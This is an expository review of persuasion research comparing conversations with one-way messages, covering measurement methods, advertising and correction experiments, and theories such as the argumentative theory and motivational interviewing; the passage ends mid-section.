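# Conversation versus One-Way Messages in Persuasion Research

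## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion research is the study of how, and how much, one party changes another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Most of its evidence concerns one-way messages, such as advertisements, leaflets, or a few paragraphs of argument that a volunteer reads during a survey. These messages tend to have very little effect. Researchers in political science, psychology and marketing have long asked whether conversations persuade people more, and the question has become practical since AI systems began to hold persuasive conversations with large numbers of people.

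A one-way message is a persuasive text, advertisement, leaflet or recording that stays the same whatever the recipient says or thinks. A dialogue is an exchange in which each side can reply to the other. The persuader is the person or AI system trying to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view researchers measure.

Dialogues differ from one-way messages in more ways than allowing people to reply. A ten-minute doorstep conversation lasts longer than a glance at a leaflet, can convey more facts, and happens only with people willing to open the door. Responsiveness is the part of a dialogue's effect that comes from tailoring replies to the individual, with time and information held equal. Most of the dispute about conversation is over how large that part is.

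Real channels fall at various points between a leaflet and a free conversation.

| Channel | Can the persuadee answer? | Can the persuader adapt? | Can a researcher tell who received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or leaflet | No | No | Hardly ever |
| Television advertisement | No | No | Rarely |
| Recorded phone call | Only by hanging up | No | Partly: someone picked up |
| Live phone call | Yes | As far as the script allows | Yes |
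| Doorstep visit | Yes | As far as the script allows, with the person in view | Yes |
| Online chat with a person or an AI system | Yes | At every turn | Yes, with a full transcript |

Phone calls and door-to-door visits are not always conversations. A caller who reads a script to the end delivers something close to a recording, and a canvasser who has only twenty seconds may do the same. Channels also differ in several ways at once. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) re-analyses a well-known trial by Alan Gerber and Donald Green that compared door-to-door visits, phone calls and mailers as ways of getting people to vote. A trial like that can rank the three methods, but it cannot show whether the visits did well because the canvasser listened, because the visit took longer, or because a stranger at the door is hard to ignore.

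### Measuring a change of mind

Nobody can observe what a person would have thought without the message, so researchers randomly assign who receives it. The groups then start out alike apart from luck, and a later gap between their average opinions estimates the message's effect. In a survey experiment, this all happens inside one questionnaire, and randomisation alone lets researchers interpret the differences between groups as effects, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. In a field experiment, people receive the message in ordinary life, by post, phone or a knock at the door, and researchers collect the outcome separately.

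Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, estimated that detecting a small effect could cost under $500 in a survey experiment with online workers, but well over $1 million in a field experiment of the usual design. This difference in cost is probably one reason researchers know more about short texts read by paid volunteers than about conversations.

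Some studies take their outcomes from official records, as Gerber and Green's trial did with voter turnout. But getting a sympathiser to vote is different from changing an opponent's mind, and a method can be good at one and useless at the other. Researchers have to measure opinions with surveys, usually by converting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where each step is a percentage point. If average support is 50 in the group left alone and 55 in the group that had the conversation, the effect is 5 points.

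Effects in points are easy to read but hard to compare across studies. A 5-point change is large on a question where nearly everyone gives the same answer and small on one where answers are scattered from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore also report the effect in standard deviations, written *d*, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the outcome. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 5-point effect is a *d* of 0.2. A yes-or-no question that divides people evenly has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the same 5-point effect is a *d* of 0.1, which is small by convention.

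Effects this size are hard to distinguish from noise, so the better studies measure opinions before the message as well as after. Researchers can then compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which works best when several questions are combined into one index. In the case that Broockman and colleagues describe, answers to a single question before the experiment explained about a quarter of the variation in later answers, while an index explained 81 per cent. Using the index cuts the unexplained variation from about 75 per cent to 19, so the study needs roughly a quarter as many people.

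Follow-up surveys, taken days or months later, measure retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If an effect of 10 points on the day falls to 4 points a month later, retention is 40 per cent. A message can also bias the follow-up results by influencing who answers the survey. Broockman and colleagues give the example of calls on behalf of Hillary Clinton that put Donald Trump's supporters off answering questions afterwards. The remaining respondents would then favour Clinton more, making the calls look persuasive even if they changed nobody's mind. A baseline survey helps here too, because it shows whether the people who dropped out of one group held different opinions from those who dropped out of the other.

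The measured effect also depends on the control group. A passive control group receives nothing, while an active one receives something similar that lacks the ingredient under test. Suppose a ten-minute conversation about immigration moves people 6 points compared with people left alone. Those 6 points combine the effects of the arguments, the company, the attention and any wish to please the researcher. Comparing the conversation with a ten-minute chat about recycling shows what its persuasive content adds. Only a comparison with a text that makes the same arguments and takes the same time to read isolates the effect of the exchange itself. Studies of conversation use all three kinds of comparison, so their results measure different things.

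### From doors knocked on to people reached

Most persuasion attempts in the field reach nobody, because people are out, do not answer, or shut the door. Researchers therefore start with the effect of assignment, which is the difference between everyone randomly assigned to be contacted and everyone not assigned, whether or not they were reached. Random assignment means the two groups should be similar apart from the attempted contact. Comparing people who talked with people who did not would be misleading, because people who open doors to strangers differ from those who don't.

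The effect of assignment understates what a conversation does to someone who actually has one. If the attempt changes nothing for people whom the canvasser never met, the whole difference must come from those who answered, and a division recovers it:

effect among those reached = effect of assignment ÷ share reached

Suppose half of 20,000 voters are assigned a visit, and canvassers speak to a quarter of that half, or 2,500 people. Afterwards, average support is 50 in the group not assigned visits and 52 in the group assigned them. A 2-point difference across 10,000 people is 20,000 points in total. Since only 2,500 people had a conversation, those 2,500 people moved by 8 points on average, which is 2 divided by 0.25.

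Both numbers are correct. The 2 is useful to a campaign that pays for every knock, while the 8 measures how persuasive a conversation is. A fair comparison with a survey experiment also requires the 8, because everyone who takes part in the experiment sees the message.

Dividing by the share of people reached magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. If the margin of error on the 2 points is 1.5 either way, the estimate for those reached runs from 2 points to 14. The estimate also assumes that canvassing has no effect on people who don't answer the door. If the canvassers left a leaflet at each of the 7,500 doors where no one answered, and the leaflet moved those people by one point, it would account for 7,500 of the 20,000 points, and the effect of a conversation would drop from 8 points to 5.

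Talk within households can also violate the assumption that a call affects only the person who answers it. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) analyzes an experiment on 5,190 two-voter households in which callers tried to phone only one of the two people. If such talk is ignored, the estimated effect on turnout is about 2 percentage points for being assigned a call and about 4 among those reached. But if the people who took the call discussed it with the other voter in their household, neither figure has a clear meaning as an effect of the call.

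Even a sound estimate describes only the people who can be reached. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* treats age and household size as likely predictors of who is at home and answers. *Bridging Local and Population Causal Effects* (2026) revisits canvassing experiments in six cities and adds that a lasting interest in civic life may affect both whether people answer and how they respond to the appeal. An effect of 8 points among people who open the door, or who choose to start a chat, is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if everybody had the conversation.

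### The placebo conversation

Low contact rates also make studies far more expensive, because they require many more surveys. Broockman and colleagues give the example of a conversation that moves people 5 points. If canvassers reach only 20 per cent of the people assigned to it, the difference between the assigned groups is 1 point, and detecting that reliably takes about 80,000 completed surveys. If canvassers could reach everyone, 3,200 would be enough.

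A placebo conversation recovers most of the precision lost when people don't answer the door. Canvassers also visit the control group but talk about something unrelated, and the analysis compares only people who opened the door in either group. Nickerson's *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* (2005) sets out the statistical case for the method. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a later experiment in which some residents who came to the door heard an appeal to vote and others heard a pitch for recycling. The difference in turnout between these two groups directly estimates the appeal's effect, without dividing by the contact rate.

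The gain follows from two formulas. Let *N* be the number of people assigned, *A* the share reached and σ² the variance of the outcome, meaning its spread squared. The variance of the estimated effect among those reached is then:

- without a placebo: 4σ² / (*N* × *A*²)
- with a placebo: 4σ² / (*N* × *A*)

When a quarter of doors open, the ordinary design needs four times as many people for the same precision. The placebo design requires canvassers to knock on the control group's doors, and Broockman and colleagues show that it reduces knocking only when fewer than half the doors open. It reduces surveys far more, since nobody has to interview the people who were never home. In their 5-point example, the placebo design brings the number of completed surveys back down to 3,200, according to their formulas.

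The comparison is valid only if the same kinds of people open the door in both groups, the placebo does not affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people drop out of the later surveys in both groups. The first condition is the easiest to violate. If canvassers announce their subject before recording who answered, people who dislike the subject will be missing from one group only.

Broockman and colleagues ran a placebo-controlled study in 2015 with volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center who were trying to build support for legal abortion. After 1,982 voters completed a baseline survey, volunteers went to their homes, identified each person, recorded them as reached, and only then began a conversation about either abortion or recycling. The abortion conversations lasted about ten minutes and drew on voters' own stories of mistakes in relationships. Follow-up surveys one week and five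 weeks later carried a university's name and had no visible link to the volunteers. The conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out gains above about 0.05 standard deviations. The volunteers reached around 450 voters, whereas the usual design would have needed about 46,000 for the same precision.

A placebo conversation controls for the visit, the friendly stranger and the willingness to answer the door, but it does not test whether a conversation persuades better than a written message. Even if the abortion conversations had worked, the study would not have shown whether a leaflet with the same content could have done as much.

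### Where the question came from

The idea that conversation persuades people more than the media does dates from the age of radio. Paul Lazarsfeld led a study that tracked the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, for seven months during the 1940 presidential campaign (Simply Psychology, *Two-Step Flow Theory*). *The People's Choice*, which he published with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet in 1944, showed that few of them had changed sides. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, reported that reinforcement, in which people keep the opinion they had, was about ten times as common as conversion. A study of voters in Elmira in 1948 found a ratio of nine to one.

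In *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023), a history of Lazarsfeld's research, Pooley finds that two claims recurred for years: media campaigns alone rarely change minds, and face-to-face persuasion works much better. The last chapter of *The People's Choice*, which Pooley calls speculative, concluded that "more than anything else people can move other people" and proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to attentive "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Elihu Katz judged that later studies had largely supported the two-step flow.

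Katz and Lazarsfeld had made the fullest case for the importance of personal contact in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of how women in Decatur, Illinois, made choices about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Interviewers asked the women whether they had recently changed their minds and who had influenced them, then tried to confirm the story with the person named. Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's, reviewed the wider research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Seymour-Ure (1996) recalled in *Speaking Volumes* that a generation of students learned its message as "reinforcement, not change!" Klapper explained this by arguing that people mostly choose messages they already agree with, interpret them to fit their views, and forget the rest, while their friends and groups help keep their opinions stable. He made an important exception for new issues, where people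 have no opinion to protect and the media can influence them directly.

By the standards of a modern experiment, this evidence is thin on the point that made it famous. The study relied on the Decatur women's memory of what had swayed them, rather than assigning them to a conversation or a broadcast, and memory probably favours a talk with a neighbour over a month of headlines. Gitlin's *Media Sociology* (1978), the best-known attack on this tradition, re-examined the book's own figures. On public affairs, 58 per cent of the opinion changes involved no personal contact that the women could remember. Of the people they named as having influenced them on public affairs, only 37 per cent agreed that they had, against 71 per cent for shopping. Gitlin also objected that the fieldwork predated the spread of television. The influence that Katz and Lazarsfeld traced ran between friends, relatives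 and neighbours, so it is weak evidence of how a canvasser or chatbot would influence someone it has never met.

The early studies strongly suggested that conversation persuades more than one-way messages, but they did not measure the difference, and there are now three views on the question. The first is that people resist persuasion through every channel, including conversation. Its best-known support is Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's pooled analysis of 49 campaign experiments, which found that contact in general elections had an average effect of about zero. The second is that a responsive partner is more persuasive because it can find out what is holding a particular person back and address it. The third is that conversations often persuade more because of the extra time, attention and information, which a longer and better text could also supply. Carl Hovland made a related argument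 in 1959, when he attributed much of the gap between strong laboratory effects and weak survey findings to differences in who receives the message. An experiment can separate the second and third views by giving a text and a dialogue the same facts and the same number of minutes. If responsiveness matters, the dialogue should still persuade more.

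## The view that people are hard to persuade by any channel

Much of the best evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from political advertising, because researchers have run near-identical experiments on hundreds of real ads. Older studies also usually found small average effects, but many scholars suspected that the averages hid some large ones. For example, attack ads might work on independents, or positive ads might work early in a campaign, and a study that mixed ads and audiences would miss both. Comparing separate studies could not settle this, because they differed in the ad, the audience, the year and the questions all at once.

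### Advertisements tested with one design

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated one experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched current campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a placebo. They rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote. In all, the researchers ran 59 experiments, testing 49 ads on 34,000 people.

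The average ad shifted ratings of the candidate in the intended direction by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were about the same in swing states as elsewhere, for attack ads as for positive ones, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to ads for their own side.

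The experiments also show how a belief in large effects could arise by accident. A single test on 1,000 people is noisy, and a few of the 59 gave striking results. According to the paper's *Errata*, one ad in the last days of the campaign appeared to shift ratings by 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one ad that worked very well and three that backfired, and theorists could have proposed explanations for all four.

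In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed a much larger collection, 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and about half a million respondents, and came from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. The archive includes every eligible experiment whatever its result, so nobody could leave out the failures. Some respondents watched a campaign ad and others a public service announcement, for instance on texting while driving. Everyone then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

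The table compares these results with those from 2016. The last column shows how much the ads' true effects are estimated to have differed, after removing variation due to chance. The 2018 figure in that column is the corrected one from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

| Ads tested | Average effect on vote choice (percentage points) | Spread between ads (standard deviation, percentage points) |
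|---|---|---|
| 2016 presidential race | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2018 races below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020 races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Ads had the largest effects in races for lower offices, probably because voters knew less about the candidates. The 2018 average is the least reliable of the archive's three averages because people who saw the placebo were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis excluded those answers. The 2016 estimate of the spread in ad effects is also rough and comes from much smaller experiments. The larger archive suggests that the effects of presidential ads differ far less.

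An ad one standard deviation better than average is about 50 per cent more persuasive, which matters to a campaign with millions of viewers, but the absolute gain is very small. In the 2020 presidential race, even an ad two standard deviations above the average would have moved viewers by only about 1.5 points. The researchers also could not find features that reliably make an ad more persuasive. They examined tone, emotion, testimonials, new facts and many other features that academics and consultants recommend, and what worked in one set of elections usually failed in another. The one consistent result was that pushier ads improved ratings of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but this did not hold for votes.

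This suggests a limit on how persuasive better writing can make a one-way message, whoever writes it. An AI system that always matched the best ads in the archive would still move presidential votes by only a percentage point or two per viewing.

Effects in ordinary life are probably much smaller still, because survey respondents watch the ad when asked and answer questions immediately afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues used an existing estimate that television advertising costs a campaign about $200 per vote gained to calculate that the survey effects were roughly a hundred times larger than the effects in the field. But these experiments measure the effect of one extra viewing, and a campaign airs its ads many thousands of times. Coppock and colleagues found similar effects in swing states, where people see far more ads, so the effect of each viewing may not shrink quickly with repetition.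 If so, many small effects could together decide a close election.

### Opposed groups moving the same way

Coppock (2021) makes a similar case about policy in *Persuasion in Parallel*, published as a book in 2022. He argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue read the same argument, both move towards it by similar, usually small, amounts, so the gap they started with remains.

One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, and everyone then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points toward the idea and Democrats 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it moved Republicans 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, although the estimate for Democrats is too uncertain to rule out zero. Democrats in both samples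 started out much more hostile to the idea than Republicans, but the article did not make them more hostile.

Only some of these effects are small. The shift among Republican online workers is equivalent to 19 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the smallest of the four is about 5. Coppock puts the typical effect of something like an op-ed or a video advertisement at around 5 percentage points, or a *d* of 0.1. That is several times the effect of a presidential ad. People seem to be hardest to persuade about things they have already heard a lot about. By 2016 nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while many people had probably given little thought to a flat tax. Klapper made the same exception for new issues in 1960.

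There is also some dispute about how parallel the movement is. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a group chat about the book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether the pattern still counts as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The difference matters politically because an argument that moves its existing supporters furthest will widen the gap between the parties.

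Sides also pointed to group cues, which Coppock deliberately leaves out. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for example, tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. If most political communication carries such cues, people outside experiments may often change their views in opposite directions, even though arguments alone would move them the same way.

The effects also fade. Coppock finds that after ten days an argument retains between a third and a half of its initial effect on average. In the one study where he measured again after 30 days, the effect had not fallen further since day 10. The flat tax article's effect faded less than average among online workers, with 80 per cent left for Republicans and 58 per cent for Democrats.

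### The rise and fading of the backfire effect

The more pessimistic idea that contradicting people makes them believe the disputed claim more strongly was popular for several years. Its best-known source is *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and Reifler asked students to read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, for example about the war in Iraq. Some versions included a correction. The students then rated their agreement with the false claim on a five-point scale.

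Nyhan and Reifler expected the correction's effect to depend on the reader's politics, so they estimated this equation:

agreement = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × (correction × ideology) + β₄ × political knowledge

The effect of the correction on a person is then β₁ + β₃ × ideology. Suppose ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative), conservatives like the false claim, β₁ is −0.5, and β₃ is 0.2. The correction lowers agreement with the claim by 1.1 points among the most liberal readers and by 0.5 among centrists, and raises it by 0.1 among the most conservative. In the group that likes the claim, an effect near zero would be resistance, and Nyhan and Reifler called an effect above zero a backfire effect.

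Some researchers have proposed that unwelcome information prompts people to think of counterarguments. Someone who does this vigorously enough may end up with more reasons for their original belief than they started with.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, recalls that the original paper found a backfire effect in two of five studies, and only among people already inclined to believe the claim. Journalists and other researchers nevertheless cited that paper as proof that corrections are generally counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive.

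Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. Their replication, published in 2019, found no evidence of it across numerous experiments. In a later book, *False Alarm*, they tested more than fifty corrections and found no cases of it. In a further study with Nyhan and Reifler, correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made both his supporters' and his opponents' beliefs more accurate.

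Measurement error probably explains some of the earlier backfire findings, a possibility that Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer raised in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020). If people answer the same question slightly differently from one day to the next, some who read a correction will seem to have moved the wrong way even though their beliefs have not changed. Random assignment balances these errors on average, but they may not balance in a small subgroup, and backfire findings usually rest on subgroups. Measuring belief with several questions reduces the risk, for the same reason that an index helped in the canvassing study described earlier.

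The idea may also have survived because it matches how political arguments feel. In an early draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. Afterwards, she likes the uncle far less, and her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 out of 100 because she now associates it with people like him. But her support for other border security measures rises from 20 to 25. The example is invented, but it illustrates how researchers and journalists sometimes mistakenly report that people "rejected" a message when the evidence shows only that they disliked it.

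Nyhan argues that although corrections work, false beliefs last because the effects of corrections fade, corrections rarely reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claims. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

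Eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants in all, measured how quickly the effects of factual corrections fade. After a week, 49 per cent of the effect remained. After more than two weeks, the share was 34 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives these figures to replace the 66 and 50 per cent in the published article. The corrections also changed factual beliefs about thirteen times as much as they changed feelings towards the people and institutions concerned. Persuading someone of a fact may therefore gain a candidate very little support.

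"No backfire" and "small effects" are easy to confuse but compatible. The first is about the direction in which people move, and the second is about how far. If an ad moved half its audience up 11 points and the other half down 9, the average would rise by only 1 point, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the ad had influenced nobody. Since large shifts in the wrong direction are rare, a small average cannot come from this kind of cancelling.

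A small average effect could still come from a few people changing their minds completely while everyone else stays put, because experiments measure group averages, not individual changes. Researchers can also miss a responsive group they did not think to separate. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but affected particular subgroups. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test traits such as personality or interest in politics. Their evidence makes large hidden effects among Democrats, Republicans or swing-state voters unlikely, but a persuader who knew much more about each person might find differences that they could not.

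### Mercier's case against gullibility

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to persuade because they filter what they hear. If listeners had routinely believed things that harmed them, he reasons, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have evolved. People compare a claim with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. They may still accept a claim that fits badly with those beliefs if the speaker gives a good argument for it from premises they accept. On this account, propaganda and advertising work mainly when they tell people what they were already inclined to think.

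Bayes' rule, which Coppock uses as a model of how people process information, gives a more exact version of this idea. Let *p* be the listener's belief that a claim is true before hearing it. Let *a* be the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* the probability that they would make it if it were false. The listener's belief afterwards should be:

*ap* ÷ (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

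Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true. A salesman who would make the claim whether or not it was true has equal values of *a* and *b*, so the listener's estimate stays at 20 per cent. A speaker who would make it 80 per cent of the time if true and 40 per cent if false raises the estimate to 33 per cent. A trusted expert, with values of 90 and 10 per cent, raises it to 69 per cent. The rule also permits backfire, since a listener who thinks a speaker is more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true should become less confident in it. Coppock believes that people interpret evidence similarly enough for this to be uncommon.

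In Mercier's account, fluency and charm matter only if they change how much the listener trusts the speaker. A skilled talker with poor evidence should therefore do little better than a leaflet with the same evidence. Conversation could still help, because a persuader who can ask questions may discover which premises the listener accepts, answer an objection, and show that they know the subject. If Mercier is right, dialogue should help most when the persuader has good arguments, and an AI system should gain more from knowledge than from manipulation.

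The filter he describes is clearly imperfect, however. In the 2020 election experiments, exposure to misinformation made beliefs less accurate in 13 of 24 tests. The false claims in those tests were not delivered with any special skill, and participants could not question whoever made them. People can also trust the wrong person, and a long, friendly conversation gives a dishonest persuader time to earn their trust.

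### What brief messages cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments used brief one-way messages, which weakens the case for a general resistance to persuasion. The 49 ads from 2016 differed in tone, sponsor and target, but viewers could not respond to any of them. The finding that such differences matter little may not extend to the difference between ads and conversations, which the ad experiments did not test. The view needs evidence from conversations, and that evidence is limited so far. It includes the ten-minute abortion conversations in Los Angeles, which had no detectable effect, and the personal contact experiments among the 49 campaign experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled.

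Whether resistance extends to conversation depends on what causes it. If voters barely respond to ads because they already know what they think of the candidates, a canvasser should struggle for the same reason. Competing messages and forgetting should also weaken the effect of a conversation, as they do the effect of a fact-check. But if people resist because they think of objections that nobody answers, conversation has an obvious advantage. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation for backfire was of this kind, since their readers could argue with the correction only in their heads.

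Time and attention could also matter. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Diana Mutz recalled older research in which longer messages persuaded people more than short ones, even when they contained nothing extra. Sides mentioned work by Donald Green and others suggesting that deliberation changes opinions apart from the information people receive during it. Both points suggest that the effect of a 30-second ad is a poor estimate of what a ten-minute exchange could do, though neither shows that people are persuaded by replies tailored to them.

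Two experiments by James Kuklinski and colleagues (2000), which Nyhan and Reifler review, raise the possibility that people resist information less when it bears directly on something they have just said. In the first, a telephone survey, some Illinois residents received a set of facts about welfare, which had no effect on their opinions of welfare policy. In the second, students estimated how much of the national budget was spent on welfare and said how much should be. Those who were then told the true figure did change their opinions. This was still a one-way message, since they all heard the same number, but they heard it just after giving their own estimates. The comparison between the experiments is loose because the samples and the facts also differed.

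## The view that a responsive partner persuades in ways a message cannot

People who hold the second view accept that advertisements and leaflets have small effects, but they blame much of this on the format. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess why readers disagree and never learns whether the guess was right, while a partner in conversation can ask.

There are five main proposals about how a responsive partner helps persuade people, and they make different predictions. An invented case can illustrate them all. The council wants to put a bus lane on Grace's street, and she opposes it. She has read a leaflet arguing that the lane would make buses faster, the air cleaner and the road safer. Now Tom, who supports the lane, is at her door.

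### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the main function of reasoning is to persuade others and to judge their attempts to persuade us. Psychologists have usually assumed that people reason to improve their own beliefs and decisions.

Listeners filter the claims they hear, as Mercier describes in *Not Born Yesterday*. If they rejected every surprising claim, they would miss useful information, and a speaker they don't fully trust can get a claim past the filter by giving arguments for it.

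If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should produce arguments very differently from how they judge them. When producing arguments, they should be biased, because reasons for the other side don't help to win anyone over. They should also be lazy. Mercier explains the laziness in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) with the example of a couple choosing an apartment. Martin prefers Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could object that hers would be longer, at rush hour, or through unsavoury parts of the city. Preparing an answer to every possible objection would take Martin a lot of effort, so it is easier to wait until she raises one and then point out that she goes to work only twice a week.

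When people judge someone else's arguments, they should be demanding but fair, since they lose out both by accepting bad arguments and by rejecting good ones. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They asked 237 online participants to solve five logic puzzles and explain their answers. The participants then saw each puzzle again with an answer and explanation attributed to someone else, and could change their minds. For one puzzle, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's.

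Among the 47 per cent who didn't notice the switch, 56 per cent rejected the explanation they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66 per cent of explanations for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right answers. So people were better at spotting bad arguments than they had been when writing them, but they also rejected many good ones. Logic puzzles have correct answers and little emotional weight, so people may be less fair about arguments on immigration or abortion.

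The theory implies that a few rounds of objection and reply should do what a single prepared message cannot. The speaker's first argument is often mediocre, but the listener finds its weak point and the speaker can then repair it. Without the second step, the listener is left with an objection that nobody has answered. In Mercier's example, if Martin makes his case by text message and then loses access to his phone, Sarah may end up more convinced that she was right. He explains backfire effects in the same way. His review sets out what to expect in each situation:

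| Situation | Little conflict with the person's existing view | Serious conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | The person finds reasons for the view and accepts weak ones | The side with the most easily found reasons wins |
| Receiving an argument without being able to discuss it | The person thinks of counterarguments, and the message fails or backfires | The person moves towards the argument |
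| Exchanging arguments | People who already agree may become more extreme | The best-defended opinion gains influence |

Critics have mostly questioned the evolutionary claim. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (Dogramaci, 2020) objects that Mercier and Sperber did not adequately argue that winning other people over is an evolutionary advantage. The prediction about conversation could still hold even if this objection is correct, because it depends on how people reason now, not on why they came to reason that way. *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but argues that it now also supports reflective thinking and important decisions. This is a bigger problem for the prediction, because if people can work through both sides of a question alone, a good text may give them most of what a conversation would.

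The theory's prediction is also narrower than "conversation persuades". Mercier adds that participants must share some incentives, such as wanting to know the truth. A couple choosing an apartment usually do, but a salesman and a customer may not. And if the better-defended view tends to win, Grace could just as easily persuade Tom.

### Answering the objection a person actually holds

The first mechanism comes directly from this theory. Grace tells Tom that a nurse visits her mother every morning and has to park outside the house. Tom says the plan includes a parking bay for carers. She asks whether delivery vans will fill it, and he explains that it requires a permit. She decides she can accept the lane. The leaflet was accurate, but it did not address her concern about the nurse.

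How much this helps depends on how varied people's objections are. Suppose 100 people oppose the lane, each with one objection, and the leaflet has room to answer three objections. If three common objections account for 80 of the people, a conversation could answer only 20 more people than the leaflet. If there are 20 equally common objections, the leaflet answers 15 people and a conversation could answer 85 more. The persuader also has to know the answers, which gives a well-informed persuader, human or AI, an advantage over a volunteer with a script.

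If dialogue persuades by answering each person's objections, its advantage over a text with the same facts should be largest on subjects where objections vary a lot. The people who change their minds should mainly be those who received a good answer. Researchers could test whether tailoring matters by giving some people replies written for someone with a different objection and checking whether these persuade just as well.

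### Drawing out the person's own reasons

Tom could also ask questions that lead Grace to give her own reason for the lane, without offering any himself. He asks whether anything about the buses bothers her, and she says they are so unreliable that she drives her son to school. He asks what a punctual bus would change, and she says it would save her half an hour every morning.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method based on this view. The counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying arguments. William Miller first described it in 1983 as a treatment for problem drinkers, when addiction counsellors often confronted their clients. Miller and Rollnick (2023) write in *Motivational Interviewing* that many other helping professions now use it.

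Miller and Rose set out the theory in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009). Counsellors try to elicit "change talk", anything a client says in favour of changing, and to avoid provoking "sustain talk", which favours carrying on as before. Miller linked the method to two older ideas in psychology. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words or actions conflict with their beliefs, which they may relieve by changing the beliefs. The other is self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer what they think from what they hear themselves say.

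Early studies did not find that clients who voiced more change talk (talk in favour of change) drank less or used fewer drugs afterwards. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then rated how strongly clients committed themselves, and found that those whose commitment grew during the session were more likely to stay off drugs over the next year. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), a review of 37 studies, reports that counsellors who follow the method hear more change talk, and that clients who voice it tend to do better.

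However, talking about change may not cause it. Miller and Rose doubt that chanting "I will change" 100 times would make anyone change. They suggest that people may privately reach a decision and then start to talk differently, much as a couple decide to marry before they announce it. In that case, getting someone to voice more reasons to change would achieve nothing unless it also helped them decide.

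Testing the mechanism therefore requires an experiment in which some persuaders supply reasons and others draw out the same reasons from the persuadee. If the mechanism is right, drawing reasons out should persuade more than supplying them. It should also persuade more than asking people to write down their own reasons in a survey, because otherwise a questionnaire could replace the partner. The method probably works only on people who already have some reasons to change. Drinkers often want both to stop and to carry on, so a counsellor can draw out their reasons for stopping, but someone firmly opposed to a policy may have no reasons to support it.

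### Lowering defences by listening

Grace says the council never listens to people like her. Tom could defend the consultation, but instead he says it sounds as if the council had already decided. She tells him about the library the council closed. When she finishes, she is less angry and asks him what the plan involves.

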